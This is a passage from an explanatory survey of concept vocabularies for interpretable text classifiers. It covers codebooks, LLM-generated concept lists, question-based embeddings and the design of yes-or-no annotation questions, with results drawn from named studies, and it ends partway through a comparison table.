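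The method assumes that the questions have the same order of severity for every comment. A politely worded call for violence contains the severe component without the mild one, so it fits the scale badly. The combined score also doesn't show which answers raised it. For a concept vocabulary, the separate questions would be more useful than the final score.

### Do language models follow the codebook?

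A fixed definition helps only if the annotator uses it, and a language model may rely instead on its existing associations with the category's name. Halterman and Keith tested this on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In one test, they added a rule that a category doesn't apply if the text mentions an elephant, then added a sentence about elephants to the text. The models should have excluded the category only when both the rule and the elephant sentence were present, but they did poorly at this. One model also suggested the welfare category for a sentence about education funding, even though the category's definition explicitly excluded education.

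In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made category names and definitions conflict by attaching each definition to a different category's name. If the definition of a rally appears under "march", a model that follows the definition should label a rally "march". They tried ten such rearrangements on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets. The results for Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, were as follows.

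| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Other or invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

The model did no better than guessing on the eight protest categories, since picking one at random would match the new definition 12.5 percent of the time. Further training on human-labelled texts made both models in this part of the study keep the original label more often on all three datasets, by 5 to 29 percentage points. It reliably increased their use of the new definitions in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, by 2 points.

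This test is deliberately unnatural, and a person might also make mistakes with a codebook that calls rallies marches. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers reversed the order of the categories but kept every name and definition the same. On average, 21.2 percent of the answers changed, while accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625. A researcher who checked only accuracy would therefore miss the changed labels.

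Definitions can improve classification. Tests by He and colleagues measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results across categories. The score was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with examples and rules for confusing cases. Some of those rules are hard to guess from the names. For example, an announced hunger strike counts as a threat, but one that has taken place counts as a protest. The benefit also varies by subject. When Mishra and colleagues gave the much larger Llama-3.3-70B the codebook as well as the category names, its F1 rose from 0.591 to 0.704 for political violence but fell slightly, from 0.664 to 0.652, for protests.

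Tai and Li propose reading a few texts from each common type of error before changing anything, because not every error comes from the model. The reviewer decides whether the model misapplied a clear rule, the human label was wrong, the rule was unclear, or the case would require a new rule. Only unclear rules are rewritten. In both codebooks they tried, rewriting reduced the targeted errors on texts set aside for testing.

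How a developer presents the codebook may matter too. Concept bottleneck models often assess each concept separately, but many codebook categories are clear only alongside related ones. Halterman and Keith give the example of a drone strike, which a model might label an assassination if it isn't shown the codebook's separate category for assassinations by drone.

### A vocabulary of adjectives

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) uses a hand-made list directly as the vocabulary of a concept bottleneck model. The model recognises hate speech and counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate. Its concepts are about 240 adjectives, such as "dehumanizing", "sexist", "conciliatory" and "fact-based". The researchers took an initial set from earlier studies of hate and counter-speech, then extended and refined it with social scientists.

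To score an adjective, they ask a language model whether it describes the text. Instead of recording the answer, they add up the probabilities that the model's first word is some form of "yes":

value of adjective a for text t = Σ p(w | question about a and t), summed over the forms w of "yes"

This gives a number between 0 and 1 and avoids the randomness of sampled answers. A small neural network then multiplies each adjective's value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the values of all the adjectives, and predicts the label from the scaled values.

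Replacing conventional features based on word counts with adjectives greatly improved support vector machines on some tasks. Macro-F1 rose from 0.648 to 0.779 for classifying German posts as offensive or not, and from 0.364 to 0.602 on a dataset of seven kinds of reply to hate speech. The full adjective model averaged 0.685 over five datasets. XLM-RoBERTa-large, a conventional neural network trained on each task, averaged 0.713, but the adjective model beat it on two of the five.

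The explanations were less convincing. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues asked 15 co-workers to rate the five adjectives that the model treated as most relevant to each reply to hate speech. They rated 42 percent of the adjectives relevant, 30 percent possibly relevant and 28 percent irrelevant. The relevant share was 62 percent for replies that stated facts but only 25 percent for replies that asked a question. In another dataset, the adjectives for a neutral remark about a Chicago train line included "impious" and "unfair". The ranking also shows only which adjectives had high adjusted values. Unlike a weight in a linear predictor, a high value doesn't show whether the adjective supported or opposed the predicted label, because a neural network makes the final prediction.

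Some of the adjectives also nearly restate the labels they are used to predict. "Hateful" and "preaching hate" are close to "hate speech", and "insulting" is close to "offensive". Scrambling the values of a single adjective usually made almost no difference to accuracy, but scrambling "insulting" lowered F1 for the offensive posts by 0.037.

Even when the words in a list are familiar, much of their meaning depends on the language model annotating the texts if the list doesn't define them. When the researchers added a definition of each adjective to the question, the new values had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the old ones on the two datasets they checked. The definitions didn't improve accuracy, and on YouTube comments F1 fell from 0.739 to 0.702.

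Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a list of 321 adjectives. It contained only 24 percent of the experts' adjectives, even counting synonyms as matches. Yet with GPT-4o's list, F1 was only 0.003 lower on the offensive posts and 0.019 lower on the YouTube comments. The experts' work therefore added little accuracy. It is more useful for connecting the model to earlier research, since a social scientist who already studies dehumanizing language can look up how the model uses that concept.

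### What the makers didn't foresee

One review in CEBaB praises the food but complains that the menu is no different from any other chain's. All five annotators marked the food as positive, and three of them gave the review three stars. The complaint may help explain the middling rating, but none of the four aspects on CEBaB's list covers it, and none covers price.

Adding an aspect can be inexpensive. Abraham and colleagues paid workers 35 cents per batch of ten texts labelled. At that rate, five labels per text for one more aspect would cost about 2,600 dollars, excluding any new edits. It is harder to notice that an aspect is missing, because neither the completed labels nor the agreement statistics show it. Annotators can agree perfectly about four aspects while a fifth goes unrecorded.

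Changing the list also makes studies harder to compare, which weakens one of the main reasons to use it. If a researcher revises the definition of a protest, a rise in protests between two studies may reflect the new definition. Readers can allow for this only if both codebooks are public, and often they aren't. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that most of the political-science studies it replicated hadn't published their codebooks. The replication team had to reconstruct the rules from the articles, using GPT-5.5 to help draft them.

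Tan and colleagues kept the human list and asked ChatGPT to extend it. For film reviews, people had chosen acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography, and ChatGPT's additions included the soundtrack.

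## What does a language model propose from the task description alone?

When Tan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to extend CEBaB's four restaurant aspects, its suggestions included price and menu variety, two of the subjects the human list leaves out. They gave it the existing aspects and asked which other features matter, but included no reviews in the prompt, so ChatGPT could draw only on what it had learned about restaurants in training. It also suggested cleanliness, location, waiting time, waiting area, parking, Wi-Fi and suitability for children.

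Tan and colleagues kept six of the nine suggestions and had ChatGPT fill in their values. They also added 2,000 Yelp reviews to the original 1,755 training reviews and had ChatGPT supply every concept value for the new ones. ChatGPT's values matched people's 69 to 79 percent of the time on the four human aspects. The table gives the percentage of star ratings that four neural networks predicted correctly before and after these additions. The ordinary versions use no concepts.

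| Network | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | With concepts, before | With concepts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 40.6 | 43.3 | 56.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-2 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 65.5 |
| BERT | 68.8 | 71.8 | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| RoBERTa | 71.4 | 73.1 | 71.0 | 72.9 |

The concept models improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points, and the ordinary models by 0.6 to 3.1. For each network, the concept model gained less than one point more than the ordinary one, so most of the improvement probably came from the extra reviews rather than the six new aspects. The concept models also needed a training method that blends human-labelled examples with ChatGPT-labelled ones. Without it, three of the four did worse than they had with the human aspects alone.

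### Twenty-two prompts

Sun and colleagues took nearly their whole vocabulary from ChatGPT, in three steps:

1. For each class, a person writes four example concepts. Those for negative film reviews include "uninteresting cinematography" and "lack of emotional impact".
2. The prompt presents these as features that often occur in texts of that class, and asks for a fixed number of others in the same format.
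3. The developer merges the lists for all n classes into one vocabulary, C = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ.

*Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) sets out a general template with blanks only for the class, the examples and the number of concepts. Four datasets with 22 classes in total therefore needed only 22 prompts.

| Texts | Classes | Requested per class | Final list | Some of the concepts |
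|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 100 | 208 | "excessive runtime", "stunning locations" |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 100 | 248 | "no valet service", "engaging podcasts" |
| AG News | 4 | 50 | 216 | "fan reactions and opinions", "initial public offerings (IPOs)" |
| DBpedia | 14 | 30 | 476 | "the artist's enduring legacy", "the plant's contribution to biodiversity" |

Three of the totals equal what the prompts should produce if the four human examples are kept. For DBpedia, 14 × (30 + 4) = 476. Sun and colleagues therefore seem to have removed nothing from these lists. The Yelp list has 40 more concepts than its printed prompts should produce.

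The human examples showed ChatGPT the format, but they also supplied concepts. One example for negative Yelp reviews was "overpriced". When Sun and colleagues deleted that concept from the trained model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 2,162 of those reviews as complaining about high prices. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a concept affects predictions as its name suggests, and a person wrote that concept. The Yelp prompts also named twelve kinds of business that the reviews cover, including food, hotels and media, so people supplied some knowledge of the data. The word "media" probably led ChatGPT to propose "engaging podcasts".

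Another drawback of asking about each class separately is that many of the answers contain the label. "The plant's contribution to biodiversity" can hold only for a text about a plant, so it is a leaky concept when the task is to recognise texts about plants. Sun and colleagues show the explanation for an encyclopedia entry on *Narthecium*, a genus of flowering plants, in which all five top concepts contain the word "plant". The first is the plant's historical or cultural symbolism, although the entry is about the genus's classification and where it grows.

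### Filters that see only the names

One film review in the same paper has both "touching and heartfelt moments" and "unforgettable and heartwarming moments" among its top five concepts. Many developers run filters over the generated list to remove such near-duplicates and other weak concepts. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use three filters from an earlier image system, Label-free CBM. They drop a concept if

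- its name is longer than 30 characters,
- its similarity to the name of any class is above 0.85, or
- its similarity to a concept already on the list is above 0.9.

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two text embeddings, and it equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs sorted into 100 classes, the filters cut the average number of concepts per class from 26.4 to 17.5.

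The length limit suits short visual concepts better than concepts for text. In Sun and colleagues' lists, it would keep "engaging podcasts" (17 characters) and remove "human rights violations and advocacy" (36 characters).

Checking similarity to the class name should catch concepts that restate the label, but "a sign that says barbershop" still ended up in Shi and colleagues' vocabulary for a dataset in which "barbershop" is a class. Their model then misclassified another picture as a barbershop because it gave this concept a high value, even though the picture showed no such sign. The filter may also remove a legitimate concept whose name resembles a class name. In a news classifier with the class "business", for example, "small businesses" is a subject that only some business articles cover.

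The duplicate filter may drop one of two opposites with similar names, such as "fast service" and "slow service". Its result also depends on the order of the list. Suppose concept B is too similar to both A and C, but A and C are different enough to keep together. The filter keeps A and C and drops B if A comes first, but it keeps only B if B comes first.

Tan and colleagues instead used the data to filter ChatGPT's suggestions, dropping concepts that hardly any review mentioned. They dropped Wi-Fi, parking and suitability for children, which ChatGPT had marked as "unknown" in 99.4, 98.0 and 93.2 percent of the reviews, respectively. They kept cleanliness, which was unknown in 91.8 percent. This filtering saves the work of annotating concepts that rarely apply, but 551 of the 8,113 reviews did mention suitability for children, and the model's explanations for those reviews can no longer include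 it. "Reports food poisoning" would probably be dropped too, even though it may decide the label whenever it occurs.

### Asking again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can return a different list each time. Shi and colleagues measured this by generating the vocabulary for CIFAR-100 five times and comparing all ten pairs of lists. They matched concepts one to one, counting two as the same if their similarity was above 0.75, and calculated

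semantic Jaccard similarity = m / (a + b − m)

where a and b are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of matches. For example, if one list is "tasty food, rude staff, long wait" and the other is "delicious food, long wait, high prices", there are two matches and the score is 2 / (3 + 3 − 2) = 0.5.

The average over the ten pairs was 0.48. For two lists of equal length, this means that only about 65 percent of the concepts in each have a counterpart in the other, even though the model, prompts and settings were the same.

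The true overlap may be smaller, because this comparison treats two concepts as the same from a similarity of 0.75, while the duplicate filter treats them as distinct up to 0.9. The two use slightly different embeddings, so the thresholds are not exactly comparable. The figure also comes from concept lists for photographs, and lists for text may be more or less stable. Turning off the randomness would make a rerun return the same list, but that list would still be only one of many the model could have produced.

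Changing the prompt may change the list more than rerunning the same prompt does. Shi and colleagues asked three questions about each class: its most important features, the things usually found around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Their sample answer for things found around a beer glass includes a lime and a person, which a prompt asking only about features would be unlikely to produce.

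### 5G in 2004

The larger problem is that a language model given only the class names will describe typical members of those classes, whatever the dataset contains. Sun and colleagues' model classified an AG News report that China had extended its mobile network to remote ethnic minority regions, and the top concept in its explanation was "telecommunications and 5G technology". The dated AG News articles that the paper reproduces are from 2004, many years before the first 5G networks. ChatGPT had been told that the class was science and technology news, and it listed what such news covers today.

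Some of the odd explanations come from wrong concept values, even though the vocabulary is adequate. For a one-sentence review praising a film's wit and humour, the top concepts included "stellar and diverse ensemble cast" and "stylish and unique costumes", neither of which the sentence mentions. "Great humor" would have fitted, and it was in the prompt as a human example. A better annotator could correct the values, but it couldn't supply a concept that the list lacks.

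De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, give some idea of how much such a list can leave out. They asked a language model for concepts that would help detect depression in texts, and it proposed six familiar symptoms: hopelessness, fatigue, loss of interest, self-deprecation, and changes in sleep and appetite. An ordinary neural network classified 97.2 percent of the texts correctly. A decision tree given only the six concept values reached 83.1 percent, and a more powerful method that combines many trees reached 86.9 percent.

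Errors in the values may explain part of this gap. A linear predictor reached only 50.3 percent, but the vocabulary can't be the whole reason, because the trees predicted much better from the same concepts. De Santis and colleagues' own model matched the ordinary network at 97.2 percent. That doesn't show that the six symptoms are enough, because the model works out a separate rule for each text from concept embeddings, long lists of numbers that can carry information beyond the symptoms.

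The lower accuracy may not matter to someone who wants clinical reasons, because the ordinary network may have learned quirks of the dataset that have nothing to do with depression, such as where the texts came from. But a developer who wants to find those quirks won't find them with a list of textbook symptoms.

### A thousand admission notes

A language model can also read examples before it proposes anything. K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *ClinStructor*, predict whether patients in intensive care will die, using the notes written when they were admitted. They describe their method as extracting all relevant features in a single step, because it never goes back to revise the list after seeing the predictor's errors. It does use the data, though:

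1. The language model reads 1,000 notes, half of them about patients who died. For each note it writes 20 questions that could apply to any patient, with a short name for each and an importance score from 0 to 1.
2. A program groups the resulting 20,000 questions. It links two questions if they have the same wording or the same name, and everything connected by a chain of links forms one group.
3. The program adds up the importance scores in each group and keeps the 50 groups with the highest totals. Each group contributes its highest-scoring question.

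K and colleagues ran this with two language models. The subjects of the top five questions were as follows.

| Rank | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | Medical history |
| 2 | Medications at admission | Blood pressure |
| 3 | Vital signs | Cognitive function |
| 4 | Physical examination | Medications and dosages |
| 5 | Past medical conditions | Age |

Both lists include questions about age, medications and medical history. If a person matches the questions by meaning, the overlap by Shi and colleagues' formula is 3 / (5 + 5 − 3), or about 0.43. Only the age question has the same wording in both lists, so matching by exact wording gives 0.11. Five questions from each list are too few for a firm estimate, and the full lists of 50 may overlap more.

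A doctor could have written either list without reading the notes. The scoring favours general questions, because a question that the model asks about nearly every patient gets up to 1,000 importance scores, while one that matters greatly for ten patients gets about ten. Reading the notes therefore did little to make the top of the list specific to this dataset. K and colleagues checked the final 50 questions by hand and found no duplicates, but Qwen's list has one question about significant past medical conditions and another about chronic conditions, which will often have the same answer.

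The same language model then answered all 50 questions for every patient, and a smaller model learned to predict death from the answers. With Llama's questions, the best AUC was 0.860, compared with 0.889 for models that used the full notes. With Qwen's questions, it was 0.869, compared with 0.882. The answers thus kept most of the information useful for predicting death, although 40 to 50 percent of them were "N/A" because the note didn't contain the answer or the question didn't apply.

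With only the top ten questions, the AUC was 0.849 for Llama's list but 0.741 for Qwen's, which needed 20 questions to reach 0.849. The models that answered the questions and made the predictions also differed, so the lists may not be the only cause of the gap. Still, performance seems to depend more on which model wrote the list when the list is short. K and colleagues note that their predictor reads the answers as text and has no weight for each question. A doctor can see the answers it received but not how any one of them changed the prediction.

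## What changes when concepts are written as questions?

Each of K and colleagues' final lists contained 50 concepts written as questions, whereas most of the vocabularies described earlier consist of words and short phrases. On a restaurant list, "service" only names a topic, so an annotator could reasonably enter a 1 because a review mentions the service, praises it or complains about it. The question "Does the review complain about slow service?" has a yes-or-no answer, and a reader who doubts the answer can look for the complaint in the text.

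Phrasing a concept as a question does little to make it clearer. "Complains about slow service" is as clear as a yes/no question because it is either true or false of a review, and "How is the service?" is as vague as "service". The practical advantage of a question is that a developer can send it to a language model exactly as it appears in the vocabulary, so the reader of an explanation sees the same words the model received.

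### The concept record

Ludan and colleagues keep short names in their Text Bottleneck Model but store each concept as a record with six fields. When they ask GPT-4 to write new records, they show it examples including the one below, which is for product reviews.

| Field | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Identifies the concept | Build Quality |
| Description | Sets out what the concept covers | Craftsmanship, durability and construction, including materials and design |
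| Question | Goes to the annotator | "What does the review say about the build quality of the product?" |
| Possible responses | Limit the answers | Positive, negative, uncertain, not applicable |
| Response guide | Explains when to choose each response | Positive if the product is sturdy or well made; negative if it is flimsy or breaks easily; uncertain if the review is vague or mixed; not applicable if it never mentions the subject |
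| Response mapping | Turns the response into a number | +1, −1, 0, 0 |

The question is open-ended, so it is the fixed responses and the guide that mainly make it answerable. A separate prompt first repairs faulty records, including those with ambiguous questions. The language model then receives the question, the description, the guide and the review, and fills in a value.

A complete record can still contain a poor question. The question for "Menu Variety" is "How does the review describe the variety and originality of the menu?", and the possible answers include "wide variety" and "low variety". One CEBaB reviewer complained that the menu was no different from any other chain's. A long menu of that kind has variety but no originality, so none of the possible answers fits. A reader who sees only the name "Menu Variety" also won't know that originality may have affected the value.

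### A text as a row of answers

In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) use only the question. Their method, QA-Emb, asks a language model d yes-or-no questions about a text x and records the answers as a vector v(x) in {0, 1}^d. For the review "Superb pasta, though it took an hour to get there", the questions "Does the review name a dish?", "Does the review mention the price?" and "Does the review praise the food?" give (1, 0, 1). This vector is a text embedding in which every number has a readable meaning. With a linear predictor on top, it works like a concept bottleneck model.

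Their main experiment, from 2024, used brain scans of three people who each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions in response to six prompts. Some prompts asked it to draw on neuroscience, and others showed it sentences from the stories. Two smaller language models answered the questions for ten words of the stories at a time, and a linear model predicted brain activity from the answers.

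The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured activity. This was 26 percent better than Eng1000, an older readable method with 985 features, and 5 percent better than BERT, but 7 percent worse than the best embedding from a Llama model. The 376 questions from the first three prompts reached 0.111, so adding more helped only slightly. After a statistical procedure pruned the list to 29 questions, the correlation for one listener was 0.122, compared with 0.118 for the full Eng1000.

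The pruned list contains near-duplicates. One question is whether the sentence mentions "a specific location or place", and another is whether it references one. These two have the lowest importance scores of the 29 questions, perhaps because they split the weight for location between them.

QA-Emb did less well at search. With 2,000 questions, it scored 0.45 on mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right document always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Simple word counts scored 0.37, and BM25, a standard keyword formula, scored 0.77. General questions apparently miss many of the details that distinguish one document from another.

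### Questions that separate neighbours

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, argue that questions written from a few sample texts are often too generic and get a yes too often. They illustrate the alternative with animals. "Does it live in water?" is true of whales and dolphins but also of sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" is also true of giraffes. A question about echolocation separates whales and dolphins from both. Their method, CQG-MBQA, looks for such questions in four steps:

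1. A program turns 6.8 million texts into embeddings and groups similar ones into 5,000 clusters.
2. For each cluster, GPT-4o-mini receives 6 texts from inside it, 18 from the three nearest clusters and 18 from other clusters. It writes ten questions that should get a yes for the first 6 texts and a no for the other 36.
3. GPT-4o-mini answers each question for five texts from inside the cluster and five from outside. The question's quality is the share of yes answers inside minus the share outside.
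4. The program keeps up to four of the best questions per cluster and drops those that closely resemble one it has already kept.

If the answer is yes for four of the five texts inside and one of the five outside, the quality is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The formula resembles the separation score but needs no labels. But with only five texts on each side, one unusual text changes the score by 0.2.

This procedure produced 9,614 questions. On seven tests comparing the embeddings' similarity scores for sentence pairs with people's ratings, the average rank correlation was 0.776, compared with 0.652 for questions written in the style of QA-Emb. To see why two texts count as similar, a reader has to go through every question answered yes for both texts. The average number of these fell from 1,467 to 449, which is still far too many to read.

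Some questions make little sense outside the cluster that produced them. In *QIME*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a note about a lung cancer patient with chest pain. One of the top three questions was "Is the article devoid of promoting extreme diets or quick fixes?" That question may have separated sober diet articles from dubious ones, but the answer is yes for almost any text on another subject. Tang and colleagues' own method gives the language model a list of standard medical concepts found in each cluster, which in their tests raised the average search score of their best version from 37.7 to 41.1 out of 100.

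### Broad questions above narrow ones

Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, address the length of the explanations. They build on CQG-MBQA but cluster the texts repeatedly. The first round makes 40 clusters, and each later round splits every cluster into five where possible. GPT-4o-mini writes contrasting questions at all four levels, so the questions become narrower at each successive level.

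A program then links each narrow question to the broader question in its parent cluster that the narrow one most probably implies. To find it, the program turns the questions into statements and uses a language-inference model, which estimates whether one statement implies another. For example, "the article is about a species of flies" implies "the article concerns insects". When several narrow questions are linked to the same broad question, the reader sees only the broad one.

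The table gives scores out of 100 for matching human similarity ratings, sorting texts by topic, and finding relevant documents. AnglE is the ordinary embedding, and a small network computes the answers from it in all the question-based rows.

| Method | Questions | Similarity | Topics | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Emb style | 10,654 | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| CQG-MBQA, rerun in 2026 | 16,419 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
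| Hierarchy, level 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Hierarchy, level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Hierarchy, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Hierarchy, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| AnglE | none | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

The third level has about a quarter as many questions as the fourth and does almost as well on similarity and topics. Search benefits more from the narrow questions, presumably because it has to distinguish documents on the same subject.

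The links between levels are less reliable. For many pairs of levels, a little over two thirds of the narrow questions probably imply their partners, as estimated by the same inference model that chose the partners. In one of Oda and colleagues' examples, a question about whether information appears in a clinical or educational context becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" A history lesson is educational but needn't discuss anatomy. The similarity score still depends on the answers to the narrow questions, so the shorter explanation shows the reader questions that the calculation didn't use.

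Oda and colleagues also compared broad questions with the same number of narrow ones drawn at random. When the network had to be fairly sure before answering yes, the broad questions tended to do better, especially in small sets, because the network nearly always answered no to the narrow ones. When it could answer yes with less certainty, there was little difference.

### Yes, no and neither

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of ways to score language model output, favours yes-or-no checks over graded scales and cites evidence that they improve agreement between raters. However, *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve a language model's evaluations. Graded scales can also be reliable. In *Autorubric* (2026), agreement between two rounds of annotation on 50 items had a kappa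 between 0.78 and 0.87 for three criteria with four grades each, although this version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

The survey also describes a scheme that scores positive and negative evidence separately. It would replace one graded question about "Build Quality" with two yes-or-no questions.

| The review | Build Quality | Does it praise the workmanship? | Does it criticise the workmanship? |
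|---|---|---|---|
| only praises it | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| only criticises it | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| does both | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| does neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two questions, one about praise and one about criticism, distinguish a mixed review from one that doesn't mention the feature. A linear predictor can also give each question its own weight, whereas with a single score it has to treat praise and criticism as equal and opposite. A complaint about a broken handle may well lower a rating more than praise for a sturdy one raises it.

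Omissions cause a similar problem in medical notes. If the answer to "Does the patient have chest pain?" is no, the note may rule out chest pain or just not mention it. The difference can matter because a doctor who wrote "no chest pain" probably checked. Developers can allow a third answer, as K and colleagues did with "N/A", or add a question about whether the note rules out chest pain. Without a rule for omissions, annotators decide for themselves how to treat them. In *Autorubric*, disagreements about factual accuracy typically arose because one annotation treated an omission as a fault and the other didn't.

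When a question asks whether something is absent, a model can answer yes just because the text doesn't mention it. One question in Oda and colleagues' study is whether a description has "an absence of alarming or unsafe conditions". The model answered yes for a search query that was only about what level of blood pressure is too low.

A question may also contain an assumption. "Did the staff apologise for the delay?" presupposes a delay, so the answer "no" can mean either that the staff didn't apologise for a delay or that there was no delay.

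Another choice is whether to join two conditions with "and" in one question. Sun, Huang and colleagues tell GPT-4o-mini to avoid this where possible, because in early trials it tended to combine two conditions that happened to fit the sample texts instead of finding a deeper difference. A reader who sees a no to "Was the food cold and the staff rude?" also can't tell which condition failed.

A linear predictor can only add up the weights of separate answers, so a question that joins conditions is useful when the combination matters more than its parts. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) predicts credit risk with ten yes-or-no features. One is true of applicants with at least three recent credit inquiries and no more than 25 accounts in total. Many inquiries may be more worrying for someone with few accounts.

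Butler and colleagues also require features that the language model can identify directly in the text, such as specific words or names, and forbid those that need subjective judgment. This makes the answers easy to check but can bring back the weaknesses of word lists. One of their features for recognising emotions treats phrases such as "not great" as signs of sarcasm, though people often use them sincerely.

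### One question, rewritten

van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, used disagreements to find badly worded questions. Five language models and human experts applied a 21-item checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress. On one yes-or-no item, the models agreed with the experts only about 10 percent of the time. Random guessing would usually do much better than that, so the models had probably interpreted the item consistently but differently from the experts.

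The researchers then removed conditions, split double questions, replaced vague terms and limited items to what a study can reasonably be expected to report. Agreement rose, even after correction for chance. But the experts had answered only the old wording, so the researchers had to match those answers to the new items for the comparison.

The same rules can repair an invented restaurant question, "If there was a wait, did the staff handle it properly and apologise?"

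1. **Remove the condition.** If the food came at once, neither yes nor no fits. The wait needs its own question, "Was there a wait?"
2. **Split the rest.** Staff may apologise and still handle the wait badly. This gives "Did the staff handle the wait properly?" and "Did the staff apologise?"
3. **Replace the vague word.** "Properly" could mean many things. "Did the staff offer a discount or a free item?" is easier to check.
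4. **Ask about the text.** The annotator knows only what the guest wrote. The final questions are "Does the review complain about a wait for food?", "Does the review report an apology for a delay?" and "Does the review report a discount or free item offered for a delay?"

A "no" now means only that the review doesn't report the thing in question. For the pasta review, the last two answers are clearly no, but the first still depends on whether the hour was spent waiting for the food or driving to the restaurant. A response guide could allow a yes only if the text makes clear that the guest was waiting for the food. Such a rule can get annotators to treat the sentence the same way, although it can't establish what the guest meant.

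### The price of an answer

Splitting one question into three also triples the number of answers. The number of calls to the language model is

calls = texts × questions / questions per call

For 1,000 reviews and 30 questions, this comes to 30,000 calls with one question per prompt and 1,500 with 20. Butler and colleagues put all ten questions into one prompt, so a new text takes one call, the same as asking the language model for the label directly. Batching may affect the answers, though. When He, Brandt and colleagues reversed the order of the categories in a codebook, about a fifth of the answers changed, and the order of questions in a batch could have a similar effect.

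Even with batching, asking every question about every text is too expensive for very large collections. Sun, Huang and colleagues estimated that, at 2024 prices, GPT-4o-mini would cost $244,551 to answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million texts, with 20 questions per prompt. They instead had it answer each question for 1,000 texts and trained a small network to imitate the answers, which reduced the total cost to about $41, including the training answers.

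The network matched GPT-4o-mini on 96 percent of test answers, but a program that always answered no would have scored 88 percent. When the network answered yes, its answer differed from GPT-4o-mini's about a quarter of the time. This matters because explanations mostly list the questions answered yes. Benara and colleagues trained a similar network for their 674 questions, and it matched the original answers 88.5 percent of the time. The correlation for the brain predictions fell only from 0.114 to 0.111, partly because each prediction drew on many answers, so individual errors mattered less.

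The version of Tang and colleagues' method that needs the least computation compares the embedding of the text with the embedding of each question and gives a 1 to the 256 most similar questions. It doesn't answer the questions, so a 1 means only that the question is on a related subject. For the lung cancer note, one of the top three questions was about a bacterial infection of the heart, which does not appear in the note. Yet this version had a higher average search score than the one with trained answer networks, 38.0 against 32.2.

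## Does showing the language model its errors improve the concepts?

CQG-MBQA generates questions that separate clusters of similar texts, whether or not the difference helps predict a label. When the task has labels, a developer can train a predictor early, collect the texts it gets wrong, and ask the language model for a concept that would tell them apart. Ludan and colleagues illustrate this with the two restaurant reviews from the first section, which both describe good food and a good atmosphere but differ by two stars. Their Text Bottleneck Model builds its whole vocabulary this way.

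### One concept per round

The vocabulary starts out empty, and GPT-4 writes the first concept from a random sample of labelled texts. Each later round has five steps:

1. For each training text, a program finds the ten texts with the most similar concept values and averages the predictor's error over that group. It selects the 20 texts with the highest averages.
2. GPT-4 receives these texts and their labels, along with lists of the concepts accepted and rejected so far. It writes one new concept that should separate texts with different labels.
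3. A second prompt repairs the wording. It checks that the possible answers don't overlap, that they cover every case, and that the question isn't leading. In one of its examples, "Is the product expensive?" becomes "How does the reviewer describe the cost of the product?"
4. GPT-4 fills in the new concept's values, and the program retrains the predictor with the concept included.
5. The concept stays only if the score on 100 randomly chosen training texts rises by more than a fixed threshold.

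The averaging in the first step makes sense because one badly predicted text may just have an odd label. If a group of texts has similar concept values and large errors, the vocabulary is more likely to be missing a concept.

Ludan and colleagues ran the loop for 30 rounds, usually with 250 training texts and 250 test texts. They show one round for fake news in which the vocabulary already had six concepts, including "misleading information" and "misleading language", and the program had rejected "misleading headlines". GPT-4 was instructed to avoid concepts similar to the rejected ones, but it proposed "Misleading Information in the Title". Redundancy was also the most common fault when Ludan and colleagues rated the finished concepts.

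The table shows the percentage of test texts that each method classified correctly. GPT-4's prompt included up to ten labelled examples. "Fine-tuned" means GPT-3.5 received further training on the task. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier based on word counts.

| Texts | Text Bottleneck Model | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
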